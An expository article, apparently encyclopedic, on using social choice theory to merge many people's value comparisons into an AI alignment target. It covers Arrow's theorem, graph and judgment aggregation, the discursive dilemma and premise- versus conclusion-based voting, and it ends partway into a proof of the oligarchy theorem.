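# Combining many people's value comparisons into one alignment target: impossibility theorems, manipulation and workable relaxations

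## What does it mean to combine many people's value comparisons into one target?

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems behave in line with human intentions, preferences or values. One family of proposals begins by asking many people which of two values is wiser, or which of two answers is better. A developer then merges these comparisons into a single target and trains a model on it. This kind of merging is the subject of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual votes, preferences or judgments into collective ones. The field goes back to the French scholars Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who defended rival voting methods in the eighteenth century. The economist Kenneth Arrow gave it its modern form in 1951 by asking which of all possible voting methods meet a given list of requirements, instead of examining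 methods one at a time.

### Why pool comparisons at all

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that it is not enough for a model to do what its user wants. Some users intend harm, and competition can make even loyal service harmful. For example, a model that helps one political party win votes may, under pressure from rivals, produce campaigns so persuasive that they damage public debate. If something broader than the user's wishes should guide the model, someone has to decide whose values count, so a developer cannot avoid that problem by simply deferring to the user.

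Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the task is to find fair principles, not the true morality. Even a developer who had discovered the correct moral theory could not convince everyone of it by evidence and reason, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on people who reasonably disagree. Gabriel considers three ways to find fair principles: looking for those that different moral traditions already share, asking which ones people would choose without knowing their own place in society, and combining individual views through social choice. Gabriel is wary of the third, partly because individual preferences are often inconsistent. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, are more hopeful about social choice. They expect it to produce a fairer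 system, broader public acceptance, and better answers to factual questions, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers who train a model on one pooled score are already aggregating people's values. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a numerical score to people's choices between answers and then trains the model to earn a high score. As long as the raters broadly agree, the fitting is ordinary statistical estimation. When they disagree about values, the score settles the disagreement, so the developer has in effect adopted a voting rule without choosing it. Halpern and colleagues also note that a developer can instead train several models or tailor one to each user.

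Some developers now deliberately pool public views. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method that gathers public preferences on an online deliberation platform, turns them into a written list of principles and fine-tunes a language model to follow those principles. OpenAI says in *our approach to the model spec* that it is investing in public feedback to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

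*Justice After Identity* (2026) objects to the whole approach. It treats human preferences as evidence about how a model should behave, but not as the final standard, since a majority's wishes may conflict with individual liberty or the protection of minorities. This objection limits what a pooled target can justify, but a developer who treats many people's views as evidence still needs a rule for combining them.

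### Two kinds of comparison

Klingefjord and colleagues define an alignment target as "a data structure that can be turned into an objective function", meaning a quantity that training can increase. They built theirs, the moral graph, from statements of the form "in context C, value A is wiser than value B", collected from a representative sample of 500 Americans. They define a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and cares about for its own sake. For example, one participant's value for a conversation about abortion was helping the person find people in their life with more wisdom and experience.

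The other common form of comparison is "answer 1 is better than answer 2" for a given prompt. In a 2025 exercise, OpenAI showed each participant between 5 and 20 prompts, each with four candidate answers. Three of the four covered different realistic opinions about how best to respond. Participants ranked the answers and explained their choices. A full ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons. OpenAI used the results to propose changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave.

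People can easily compare two answers, but their choice doesn't show the reason for it. Asking them to compare values brings out the reason but takes a longer interview. Both kinds of comparison have the same form when merged, since each records two items and which one the person ranked higher.

### A running example

Suppose a developer wants to know how three values rank when its chatbot advises someone in distress. Candour means telling the person the truth even when it hurts, comfort means easing their distress, and autonomy means leaving decisions to them. Three participants, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each compare every pair of values. Each participant's comparisons form a value graph, in which each value is a point, or vertex, and each comparison is an arrow, or edge, with x → y meaning "x ranks above y".

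| Participant | Ranking, highest first | Edges |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | candour, comfort, autonomy | candour → comfort, comfort → autonomy, candour → autonomy |
| Ben | comfort, autonomy, candour | comfort → autonomy, autonomy → candour, comfort → candour |
| Chloe | autonomy, candour, comfort | autonomy → candour, candour → comfort, autonomy → comfort |

*Graph Aggregation* (Endriss and Grandi, 2016) supplies the general vocabulary. Take a finite set V of values and n participants, where participant i submits a set of edges Eᵢ. The list (E₁, …, Eₙ) is a profile. An aggregation rule is a function F that turns every profile into one collective set of edges F(E₁, …, Eₙ). The rule has to cover every profile because a developer must fix it before knowing what people will submit.

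Three properties of graphs recur throughout the theory.

| Property | Meaning | A graph that has it | A graph that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | whenever x → y and y → z, also x → z | Ana's graph | candour → comfort and comfort → autonomy, without candour → autonomy |
| Complete | an edge joins every two distinct values, one way or the other | Ana's graph | candour → comfort alone, which leaves autonomy unranked |
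| Acyclic | no chain of edges leads from a value back to itself | candour → comfort and comfort → autonomy | candour → comfort, comfort → autonomy and autonomy → candour |

Cycles are awkward for training objectives that give each value a score, with higher scores for higher-ranked values. To match the cyclic graph in the last row, candour would have to outscore comfort, comfort outscore autonomy, and autonomy outscore candour, which is impossible. Cycles also make the outcome depend on the order of the comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* traces this problem through the work of the economist Charles Plott. In a knockout contest, for example, the same cyclic graph can produce different winners. If the opening pairs are candour against comfort and comfort against autonomy, candour and comfort go through and candour wins the final. If the opening pairs are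 candour against autonomy and comfort against autonomy, autonomy and comfort go through and comfort wins.

The need for completeness is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* presents arguments for and against it: a group is unlikely to put a question on its agenda unless it wants an answer, but people may disagree so deeply on some questions that the group does better to take no view.

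### Four simple rules

The majority, intersection and union rules are all quota rules, which accept an edge when at least q of the n participants accept it. The union rule requires only one participant (q = 1), and the intersection rule requires all of them (q = n). The majority rule requires more than half, so q is the smallest whole number above n/2, which is 2 in the running example.

| Edge | Who accepts it | Union (q = 1) | Majority (q = 2) | Intersection (q = 3) |
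|---|---|---|---|---|
| candour → comfort | Ana, Chloe | accept | accept | reject |
| comfort → candour | Ben | accept | reject | reject |
| comfort → autonomy | Ana, Ben | accept | accept | reject |
| autonomy → comfort | Chloe | accept | reject | reject |
| autonomy → candour | Ben, Chloe | accept | accept | reject |
| candour → autonomy | Ana | accept | reject | reject |

None of these results is much use to the developer. The intersection rule returns an empty graph, which gives a model no guidance. The union rule returns all six edges, so every value ranks both above and below every other. The majority rule's three edges look more sensible pair by pair, but together they form the cycle in the earlier table.

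Each participant submitted a transitive, complete and acyclic graph, so the problem comes from merging them. Social choice theorists call a rule collectively rational with respect to a property if the collective graph has that property whenever every individual graph does. A rule can therefore be collectively rational for one property but not another. For example, the majority rule always preserves completeness when the number of participants is odd, because everyone accepts at least one of x → y and y → x, so at least one of the two edges must have majority support.

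Endriss and Grandi show that two people submitting one comparison each can be enough to lose transitivity. Suppose one person submits only x → y and another submits only y → z. Both graphs are transitive because each has only one edge, so there is no chain for the condition to apply to. The union rule merges them into a graph with x → y and y → z but not x → z. This graph is not transitive, even though the two people did not contradict each other and neither made a mistake.

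### Six requirements and their doubts

Besides sensible output, a designer wants a rule to respond to its participants in certain ways, which social choice theorists write down as axioms. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes such axioms as a way to compare aggregation rules and finds them directly relevant to training on human preferences. These requirements are less certain than the word "axiom" suggests. Arrow called his own conditions value judgments, and people can reasonably reject any of the six below.

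Unanimity requires a rule to accept every edge that all participants accept. If Ana, Ben and Chloe all ranked candour above comfort, the developer could hardly justify to any of them a target that left that ranking out. Arrow thought one could dispute the principle only on "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". But Gabriel points out that people in the past widely accepted practices that later generations recognised as serious injustices, and that people today may be making similar errors. A rule that must follow unanimous opinion would build a shared error into the target.

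Groundedness requires a rule to reject every edge that nobody accepts. An auditor can trace each edge in the target to at least one person, and the developer cannot add comparisons of its own. However, Halpern and colleagues point out that people judge only a small fraction of the possible answers, so a trained model has to generalise to answers that nobody has compared. The union example shows the same problem. The obvious repair is to add x → z, but a grounded rule cannot do so because neither person submitted that edge.

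Independence is the most disputed of the six. It makes the decision on an edge depend only on which participants accept that edge. For example, whether candour ends up above comfort may not depend on where anyone places autonomy. This simplifies the calculation, since the developer can settle each pair separately. It also prevents a participant who favours candour from helping it against comfort by pretending to rank comfort below autonomy. The political scientists Iain McLean and Gerry Mackie disagree about the condition. McLean warned that without it "you have gross manipulability", while Mackie objected that it throws away relevant information. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would require the collective ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore how voters felt about Ralph Nader, a third candidate. *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem* (Maskin, 2024)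 calls Arrow's version "unjustifiably strong".

A neutral rule treats all edges equally, so if exactly the same people accept two edges, the rule accepts both or neither. This stops a developer from favouring some values by requiring less support for them. Courts deliberately depart from neutrality when they presume a defendant innocent and require more support for a guilty verdict than for an acquittal. A developer might have similar reasons to require a two-thirds majority before ranking comfort above candour, if a mistake would probably lead a chatbot to hide a danger from someone who needs to know about it. Quota rules allow this because the quota can differ between edges.

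Anonymity requires treating participants equally, so the result stays the same if Ana and Chloe exchange graphs. This is easy to defend in public and rules out giving anyone a privileged vote, but it ignores how much each person has at stake. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey showed that, in a choice between two options, weighting each vote by the voter's stake produces more total benefit than counting votes equally. In the running example, someone who often turns to a chatbot in distress arguably has more at stake than someone who never will. But weighting votes this way requires someone to measure the stakes, and whoever does so gains much of the power that anonymity was meant to spread.

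Monotonicity means that extra support for an edge never causes a rule to reject it. Without it, a participant could harm a value's chances by sincerely endorsing it. The doubt is that support may be poor evidence. If people are more often wrong than right on some factual question, the majority's chance of being correct falls towards zero as the group grows, and a monotonic rule makes the same mistake as the majority. This is the weakest of the six doubts, because a developer who expected people to be wrong more often than right would have little reason to consult them.

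The majority rule satisfies all six requirements. It still turned three orderly rankings into a cycle.

### Three levels of generality

Social choice theorists study this problem in three frameworks, which Endriss and Grandi order by generality. Preference aggregation, the most specific, requires every participant to rank all the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties, as OpenAI's participants did with the four answers to each prompt. Graph aggregation is the middle framework. It accepts any directed graphs as inputs, including those of people who compared only a few pairs, so it suits value comparisons collected in interviews.

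Judgment aggregation is the most general of these frameworks. Participants accept or reject propositions that may be logically connected, including rankings such as "candour ranks above comfort". Transitivity is one of many logical constraints. It requires anyone who accepts that candour ranks above comfort and that comfort ranks above autonomy to accept that candour ranks above autonomy. The framework can also handle claims that a comparison of two values can't express, such as "if candour ranks above comfort, the chatbot should mention risks that the user has not asked about". Developers already collect material of this sort. In a follow-up to its ranking exercise, OpenAI asked participants to rate six criteria that an answer might meet, on a scale from −10 for "avoid this" to 10 for "do this". Those ratings would become judgments on principles if they were reduced to acceptance or rejection,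 and principles can conflict with one another in more ways than rankings can.

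## Why can majority voting on linked value claims contradict itself?

Unless it ties, a majority vote on a single yes-or-no question gives a usable answer. Problems arise when the answer to one question depends on the answers to others. Dietrich and List, who helped build the theory of judgment aggregation, illustrate this with a university committee deciding whether to give a candidate tenure, a permanent post. Under the university's rules, a candidate deserves tenure if and only if they are good at both teaching and research.

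| | Good at teaching? | Good at research? | Deserves tenure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although every member applied the rule correctly, majorities judge the candidate good at teaching and good at research but undeserving of tenure, which contradicts a rule that all three accept. Members 1 and 2 form the majority on teaching, and members 1 and 3 on research. Only member 1 is in both majorities, and the other two outvote that member on tenure. Theorists call this the discursive dilemma.

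The same thing can happen when people vote on how an AI system should behave. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe vote on two principles for a chatbot that advises people in distress: that candour ranks above comfort, and that the chatbot may raise subjects the user has not raised. All three agree that the chatbot should warn a user about a danger the user has not mentioned if and only if both principles hold. Chloe ranks autonomy highest, so she wants to let the user choose the subject. Ben is happy for the chatbot to raise new subjects but puts comfort first.

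| | Candour ranks above comfort? | May raise new subjects? | Should give the warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | no | yes | no |
| Chloe | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

A developer who trained a model on all three results would teach it two principles and also teach it not to do what they require.

### From courtrooms to groups in general

The modern study of this problem began in law. Kornhauser and Sager (1986), in *Unpacking the Court*, describe a criminal appeal on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly chosen jury. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two of the three judges therefore think the trial was unfair and would reverse the conviction. But neither ground has majority support, so a court that votes on each ground separately upholds the conviction. In *The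 One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager call this kind of conflict between two ways of counting the same votes the "doctrinal paradox". According to List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, Vacca had given a similar example in 1921.

Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, extended the problem from courts to deliberative democracy, whose supporters want groups to decide by giving and weighing reasons. Pettit pointed out that this ideal does not settle whether members should vote on the reasons or on the conclusion. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give an extreme example of how the two votes can conflict. Three employees who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will support the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss of pay is bearable.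 Each doubts a different one of these claims, so every claim passes by two votes to one, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice.

List and Pettit saw a more general problem than the legal scholars' choice between two ways of deciding a case. A group of individually consistent people can hold inconsistent majority views, whether or not anyone has labelled some claims as premises and others as conclusions. This can happen even when the votes take place at different times. In another of their examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A developer who polls the public on a few principles at a time could end up in the same position.

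### A voting cycle is the same failure

The majority cycle among candour, comfort and autonomy in Section 1 is known as a Condorcet cycle. Although that example has no labelled premises, Grandi (2018) shows in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* that such a cycle and the discursive dilemma produce the same table once each comparison becomes a yes-or-no question.

| | Candour above comfort? | Comfort above autonomy? | Candour above autonomy? |
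|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | no | yes | no |
| Chloe | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Transitivity links the claims here, as the tenure rule did before. The three propositions "x ranks above y", "y ranks above z" and "x does not rank above z" cannot all be true of a transitive ranking, although any two of them can. Each participant avoids the contradiction by rejecting at least one of the three. Each proposition still gets a majority, because a different person rejects each one.

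Unlike transitivity, the tenure rule runs in both directions, so the candidate's success also implies both premises. Under transitivity, someone can accept the conclusion but reject a premise. For example, a person who ranks comfort first, candour second and autonomy third accepts that candour ranks above autonomy but rejects that candour ranks above comfort. The cycle is harder to repair because no comparison is naturally the conclusion of the other two.

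### The List–Pettit theorem

The developer might hope that some rule other than majority voting would avoid the problem. List and Pettit proved that a large class of rules cannot. Their theorem concerns a group of at least two people who judge a set of propositions. The set contains at least two basic claims, P and Q, along with "P and Q", and it contains the negation of every proposition in it. Each person's judgments must meet three standards:

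- They are complete: for every proposition, the person accepts either it or its negation.
- They are consistent: the person never accepts both a proposition and its negation.
- They are deductively closed: the person accepts every proposition in the set that follows logically from others they accept.

List and Pettit then place three conditions on the aggregation rule:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible profile of judgments that meet the three standards.
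- Anonymity: the rule treats all participants alike.
- Systematicity: the rule satisfies both independence and neutrality, so the same pattern of support leads to the same decision for every proposition and every profile.

The theorem is that no rule satisfying these three conditions always returns collective judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The proof is short. Systematicity means that only the pattern of support for a proposition matters, and anonymity means that only the number of supporters matters. So if two propositions have the same number of supporters, the group must accept both or reject both. List and Pettit then construct a profile that makes this impossible. Person 1 accepts P, Q and "P and Q". Person 2 accepts only P of these three, and person 3 accepts only Q. Any further people alternate, with person 4 accepting all three, person 5 accepting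 none, and so on.

If the number of people is odd, P, Q and "not both P and Q" have the same number of supporters (two each in a group of three, three each in a group of five). If the group accepts all three claims, it must also accept "P and Q" by deductive closure, which contradicts "not both P and Q". If it accepts none of them, it must accept "P and Q" by completeness, because it has rejected the negation. But P follows from "P and Q", so the group must also accept P, which it has rejected. If the number of people is even, "P and Q" and its negation have equal support, so the group is inconsistent if it accepts both and incomplete if it accepts neither.

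The proof does not assume that extra support helps a proposition, or that the group must accept what everyone accepts. It therefore covers two-thirds majorities and even rules under which the minority wins. It also assumes ideally rational participants, so better-informed or more careful people would not remove the problem. Systematicity is the condition most open to doubt, and List and Pettit call it demanding. It requires a group to decide "should give the warning" by the same rule as the principles behind it, and there may be good reasons to use different rules.

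### Which sets of claims cause trouble

Majority voting gives consistent results on many sets of linked claims. Suppose the only questions are whether a chatbot must never lie and whether it must never lie about medical risks. Everyone who accepts the broader claim also accepts the narrower one, so the narrower one has at least as many supporters, and a majority vote cannot adopt the broader claim while rejecting the narrower one.

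Majority voting can contradict itself on sets of claims that contain a conflict that takes three or more claims to produce. Theorists call a set of propositions minimally inconsistent if its members cannot all be true, but removing any one makes the rest consistent. "Good at teaching", "good at research" and "does not deserve tenure" form such a set under the university's rule. With an odd number of voters, majority voting always gives a consistent result if and only if no minimally inconsistent set among the propositions and their negations has more than two members. The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe established this result, and Grandi gives a direct proof of an equivalent version.

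Majority voting on linked claims can contradict itself because three majorities of the same group need not have any member in common. Any two majorities share at least one member, so if one accepts p and another accepts q, someone accepts both, and p and q must be compatible. But suppose three claims are minimally inconsistent, meaning that any two can be true together but all three cannot. If each of three voters rejects a different claim and accepts the other two, every voter is consistent, yet each claim wins by two votes to one. This can happen without any explicit chain of reasoning. If a list of principles has room for only two of three proposed additions, and each of three people votes for a different pair, all three additions win a majority.

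Other rules can sometimes succeed where majority voting fails. Whether they can depends on two further properties of the propositions on the agenda.

An agenda is even-number-negatable if it has a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when two of its members are replaced by their negations. In the tenure agenda, it is inconsistent to judge someone a good teacher and a good researcher who does not deserve tenure, but changing "good" to "bad" in both places removes the inconsistency. Agendas without this property are unusual. One example consists of a, b and "a if and only if b". Three people can always reach consistent results on this agenda by accepting each proposition that an odd number of them accept. This rule is strange, because a second supporter can turn acceptance into rejection.

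An agenda is totally blocked if a chain of inferences leads from any proposition to any other, where each step may use other propositions on the agenda as extra assumptions. Rankings of three values have this property, and a chain can even lead from a comparison to its opposite:

1. Candour ranks above comfort. If comfort ranks above autonomy, then candour ranks above autonomy.
2. Candour ranks above autonomy. If comfort ranks above candour, then comfort ranks above autonomy.
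3. Comfort ranks above autonomy. If autonomy ranks above candour, then comfort ranks above candour.

The extra assumptions differ from step to step, so this does not prove that a ranking contradicts itself. It matters for rules that satisfy independence and unanimity. Suppose Ana and Chloe's support alone is enough to place candour above comfort. If everyone also ranks comfort above autonomy, the group must place candour above autonomy, so Ana and Chloe's support must be enough for that comparison too. Repeating the argument along the chain shows that the same two people can decide every comparison, in either direction. Under such a rule, a developer therefore cannot require more support for some comparisons than for others.

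List's review collects four results that show exactly when the only possible aggregation rules are dictatorships or something close to them. All four assume at least three people, universal domain and a collective result that is always complete and consistent.

| Property of the agenda | Further conditions on the rule | Rules that remain | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minimally inconsistent set of three or more; even-number-negatable | Systematicity | Dictatorships and inverse dictatorships | Dietrich and List |
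| A minimally inconsistent set of three or more | Systematicity, monotonicity | Dictatorships | Nehring and Puppe |
| Totally blocked; even-number-negatable | Independence, unanimity | Dictatorships | Dokow and Holzman; Dietrich and List proved one direction |
| Totally blocked | Independence, unanimity, monotonicity | Dictatorships | Nehring and Puppe |

An inverse dictatorship always adopts the opposite of one person's judgments. Conversely, if the agenda lacks the property stated in a result, some other rule meets that result's conditions.

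Dietrich and List (2013) point out in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* that rankings of three or more options are both totally blocked and even-number-negatable, so all four results apply to them. For rankings, the result in the third row is a counterpart of Arrow's theorem. The tenure agenda is not totally blocked, so the committee can avoid contradictions by accepting each positive claim only if every member accepts it, and otherwise accepting its negation. In the example, it would conclude that the candidate is not good at teaching, not good at research and does not deserve tenure. This rule treats every member equally, and its results are always consistent because all members support tenure exactly when all of them accept both premises.

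The result is a heavy bias, since a single doubter can establish that a candidate is a bad teacher. In *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) show that on all the standard agendas, including the tenure agenda, no anonymous rule that avoids such bias by treating each claim and its negation alike can always return a complete and consistent result. A developer might accept the bias for dangerous behaviour, where refusing is a sensible default, but it makes less sense for the chatbot's warning, where saying nothing may be more dangerous.

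### Voting on the reasons or on the conclusion

Premise-based voting takes a majority vote on each reason and derives the conclusion from the results. Conclusion-based voting takes a vote only on the conclusion and leaves the reasons undecided. In the earlier examples, tenure is granted and the chatbot gives the warning under premise-based voting, but neither happens under conclusion-based voting. Both procedures avoid contradiction because neither holds binding votes on both the reasons and the conclusion. *Judgment aggregation* (Dietrich, 2006) proves that a general form of premise-based voting works when the premises are logically independent, meaning that any combination of yes and no answers is possible.

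The democratic argument for premise-based voting is that a group should be able to justify its decisions with reasons it has endorsed. Someone who disagrees with the chatbot's warning can then challenge a particular principle. Kornhauser and Sager add that deciding issue by issue helps a court treat similar cases alike, because its view on each issue carries over to later cases.

Another argument concerns accuracy and uses Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to judge a factual question correctly, and voters err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Suppose each voter independently has a 60% chance of judging each of two premises correctly, with errors on the two premises also independent, and the conclusion is true only if both premises are. If both are true, a voter has only a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of accepting both,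 so most voters will probably reject a true conclusion. The table gives the chance that the group reaches the right conclusion.

| Voters | Which premises are true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | both | 42% | 30% |
| 3 | only one | 77% | 85% |
| 101 | both | about 96% | under 1% |
| 101 | only one | about 98% | over 99% |

In a large group, premise-based voting does well in both situations, while conclusion-based voting almost always rejects a true conclusion. In a small group the advantage is less clear, because conclusion-based voting does better when one of the premises is false.

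The argument only works if the premises have correct answers. Kornhauser and Sager distinguish a judgment, such as "meat is healthier than fish", from a preference, such as "I prefer meat". People can have different preferences without anyone being wrong, which isn't true of conflicting judgments. The moral graph's question, which of two values is *wiser*, calls for a judgment. If people were asked which answer they like better, they would give preferences, which don't become more accurate as the group grows. Even when people make judgments, those who share a culture or a source of information may make the same mistakes, and the argument assumes that errors are independent.

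Conclusion-based voting can also be defended on democratic grounds, because people can agree on what to do without agreeing on why, and their reasons can stay private. It also protects them from outcomes they reject. In the workplace example, premise-based voting would impose a pay sacrifice that all three employees oppose. Conclusion-based voting is also less open to manipulation through insincere voting.

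Another weakness of premise-based voting is that someone has to choose the premises. Dietrich imagines a cabinet in which two-thirds of ministers oppose higher spending on education. Different two-thirds majorities believe that the country can afford a budget deficit and that, if it can, spending on education should rise. The ministers would reject the increase if they voted on it directly, but would be committed to it if they voted on the other two claims and accepted what follows. Whoever writes the ballot can therefore choose the outcome, even if every minister votes sincerely.

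This power is especially clear with rankings. In the cycle among candour, comfort and autonomy, the developer's choice of premises decides which participant gets exactly the ranking they asked for. To apply premise-based voting, the developer has to choose two of the three comparisons as premises and derive the third. If the premises are candour against comfort and comfort against autonomy, the result is Ana's ranking. If they are comfort against autonomy and autonomy against candour, the result is Ben's. The remaining pair gives Chloe's.

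Kornhauser and Sager conclude in their 1993 article that neither method is always better. They propose that judges facing a paradoxical case discuss factors such as how serious the consequences are and whether the outcome matters more than the reasons for it, then hold a "metavote" on which method to use. A developer could ask its participants the same question, preferably before anyone knows which result each method would produce.

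### Constitutions and ratings

Two common ways of consulting the public about AI resemble these two procedures. The method in *Collective Constitutional AI* looks like premise-based voting, because people settle the principles and the model's behaviour is supposed to follow from them. Asking people to rate or rank a model's answers looks like conclusion-based voting, because the developer can use the results without settling the reasons behind them.

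A publicly chosen constitution may lead to specific answers that most of the public would reject, as in the workplace example. Ratings may favour answers that conflict with principles most of the same people hold. Neither conflict necessarily means that the participants were confused or that the training failed.

Under the university's rule, the judgments on teaching and research determine the tenure decision, but a constitution's principles, such as "be honest" and "respect the user's choices", do not settle what a chatbot should say to a particular person in distress. List and Pettit note that premise-based voting can leave questions open when the premises do not determine an answer. In AI training, the developer's methods and the model's interpretation of the principles fill that gap, and the public has voted on neither. The principles may also depend logically on one another, in which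 case separate majorities can approve a set that no model could fully satisfy.

The comparison between ratings and conclusion-based voting is weaker still. A tenure committee reaches one conclusion, whereas raters judge many answers and the developer wants the model to extend the pattern to new cases. Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 article shows why that pattern may be hard to find. In their example, three judges with different theories of free speech vote on bans on misleading advertising, leaflets in public places and corporate campaigning in referendums. The majority upholds the first ban and strikes down the other two. The court would decide the same cases the same way again, yet no judge's theory produces that set of results, and there may be no unified theory that does. A model trained on majority ratings could likewise learn a stable pattern of behaviour that reflects none of its raters'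 principles.

Developers also mix the two methods. OpenAI reasoned backwards from conclusions to premises when it used people's rankings of answers to propose changes to its written Model Spec. Logic alone does not determine which premise to change. If most people oppose the chatbot's warning, the developer could drop either the principle that candour ranks above comfort or the principle that the chatbot may raise new subjects, even though a majority supports each.

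## Which fair rules always return an ordering of values?

Section 2 includes a counterpart of Arrow's theorem. Endriss and Grandi restate the theorem itself for graphs. Suppose an aggregation rule is unanimous, grounded and independent, and returns a reflexive, transitive and complete graph whenever every participant submits one. If there are at least three values, the rule must be a dictatorship, meaning it always returns the graph of one fixed participant.

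A reflexive graph has an edge from every value to itself. This makes sense if an edge means "ranks at least as high as". Arrow's version uses this meaning to allow ties, so two tied values have edges in both directions. The theorem also holds for strict rankings, in which no value ranks above itself, and the examples below use them.

Arrow required independence and the Pareto condition, under which a rule must follow any strict ranking that all participants share. He did not require groundedness, but it follows from the Pareto condition when everyone's graph is complete. If nobody ranks x at least as high as y, then everybody ranks y strictly above x, so the rule must rank y strictly above x too and reject x → y.

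The theorem does not assume neutrality, anonymity or monotonicity, so it covers far more than majority voting. A developer could give experts extra votes, or require a larger majority for some edges than for others, and the decision on each edge would still depend only on who accepts it. If such a rule also satisfies unanimity and groundedness, then either one person decides everything or some profile produces a result that is not an ordering.

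### Winning coalitions

The proof examines which groups of people, or coalitions, can decide an edge. A coalition wins an edge if the rule accepts the edge when exactly the members of that coalition accept it. The winning coalitions for each edge fully determine an independent rule. If Dina and Emil join Ana, Ben and Chloe, the five people can form 32 coalitions, counting the empty one. Under the majority rule, the 16 coalitions with at least three members win.

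Each of the other requirements on a rule becomes a condition on this list.

| Requirement | Condition on the winning coalitions |
|---|---|
| Unanimity | All five people together win every edge |
| Groundedness | The empty coalition wins no edge |
| Monotonicity | If a coalition wins an edge, so does any larger coalition that contains it |
| Neutrality | The same coalitions win every edge |
| Anonymity | Only the size of a coalition matters |

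In an oligarchy, the winning coalitions are a fixed group, such as Ben and Chloe, and every coalition that contains the whole group. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member.

### Three features of graph properties

Endriss and Grandi explain why transitivity and completeness lead to these lists. They describe three features that a graph property can have.

A property is contagious if accepting one edge can force someone to accept a neighbouring edge, and this can happen anywhere in the graph. For example, transitivity requires anyone who already ranks comfort above autonomy, and who then ranks candour above comfort, to rank candour above autonomy as well. The formal definition describes the circumstances by two sets of edges, S⁺ and S⁻. The graph E must contain every edge in S⁺ and none in S⁻. An edge x → y spreads to an edge z → w if, for some choice of S⁺ and S⁻, every graph E that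 has the property and fits the circumstances satisfies

(x, y) ∈ E ⇒ (z, w) ∈ E.

At least one such graph must contain both edges, and at least one must contain neither. A property is contagious if one of three patterns holds for all distinct values x, y and z: x → y spreads to y → z, to z → x, or to both x → z and z → y. Transitivity follows the last pattern, because x → y spreads to x → z when the graph contains y → z, and to z → y when the graph contains z → x.

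A property is implicative if accepting two edges can force someone to accept another one. Formally, there must be sets S⁺ and S⁻ and three further edges e₁, e₂ and e₃ such that every graph with the property that fits the circumstances satisfies

(e₁ ∈ E and e₂ ∈ E) ⇒ e₃ ∈ E.

Five kinds of graph must also exist: one with none of the three edges, one with only e₁, one with only e₂, one with e₁ and e₃ but not e₂, and one with all three. Transitivity is implicative because candour → comfort and comfort → autonomy together imply candour → autonomy. A property needs only one implication of this kind to be implicative, whereas contagion must hold throughout the graph.

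A property is disjunctive if someone can be forced to accept at least one of two edges. Completeness, for example, requires either candour → comfort or comfort → candour. Formally, every graph with the property that fits some S⁺ and S⁻ satisfies

e₁ ∈ E or e₂ ∈ E,

and it must be possible to accept either edge without the other.

Richness conditions require that certain graphs exist. They matter because the proofs depend on what a rule would do if participants submitted those graphs. Endriss and Grandi checked twelve common properties for the three features.

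| Property | Meaning | Contagious | Implicative | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | x → x for every x | no | no | no |
| Irreflexivity | x → x for no x | no | no | no |
| Symmetry | if x → y, then y → x | no | no | no |
| Antisymmetry | if x → y and y → x, then x = y | no | no | no |
| Right Euclidean | if x → y and x → z, then y → z | yes | yes | no |
| Left Euclidean | if x → y and z → y, then z → x | yes | yes | no |
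| Transitivity | if x → y and y → z, then x → z | yes | yes | no |
| Negative transitivity | if x → y, then x → z or z → y | yes | no | yes |
| Connectedness | if x → y and x → z, then y → z or z → y | yes | yes | yes |
| Completeness | x → y or y → x for distinct x and y | no | no | yes |
| Nontriviality | at least one edge | no | no | yes |
| Seriality | at least one edge leads out of every value | no | no | yes |

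The four properties with none of the features are easy to preserve. Every unanimous rule preserves reflexivity, every grounded rule preserves irreflexivity, every neutral rule preserves symmetry, and the majority rule preserves antisymmetry.

These features lead to two theorems about unanimous, grounded and independent rules for at least three values. Any such rule that preserves a contagious and implicative property is an oligarchy (the Oligarchy Theorem). If the property is also disjunctive, the rule is a dictatorship (the Dictatorship Theorem). Both theorems concern only edges between distinct values. The features can also come from several properties together, provided that the richness conditions still hold when the properties are combined. Arrow's theorem is the case in which transitivity is contagious and implicative, and completeness is disjunctive.

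### Why transitivity leads to an oligarchy

Suppose a rule for the five participants is unanimous, grounded and independent, and returns a transitive graph whenever all five submit transitive graphs. The proof of the Oligarchy Theorem for this case has four steps.

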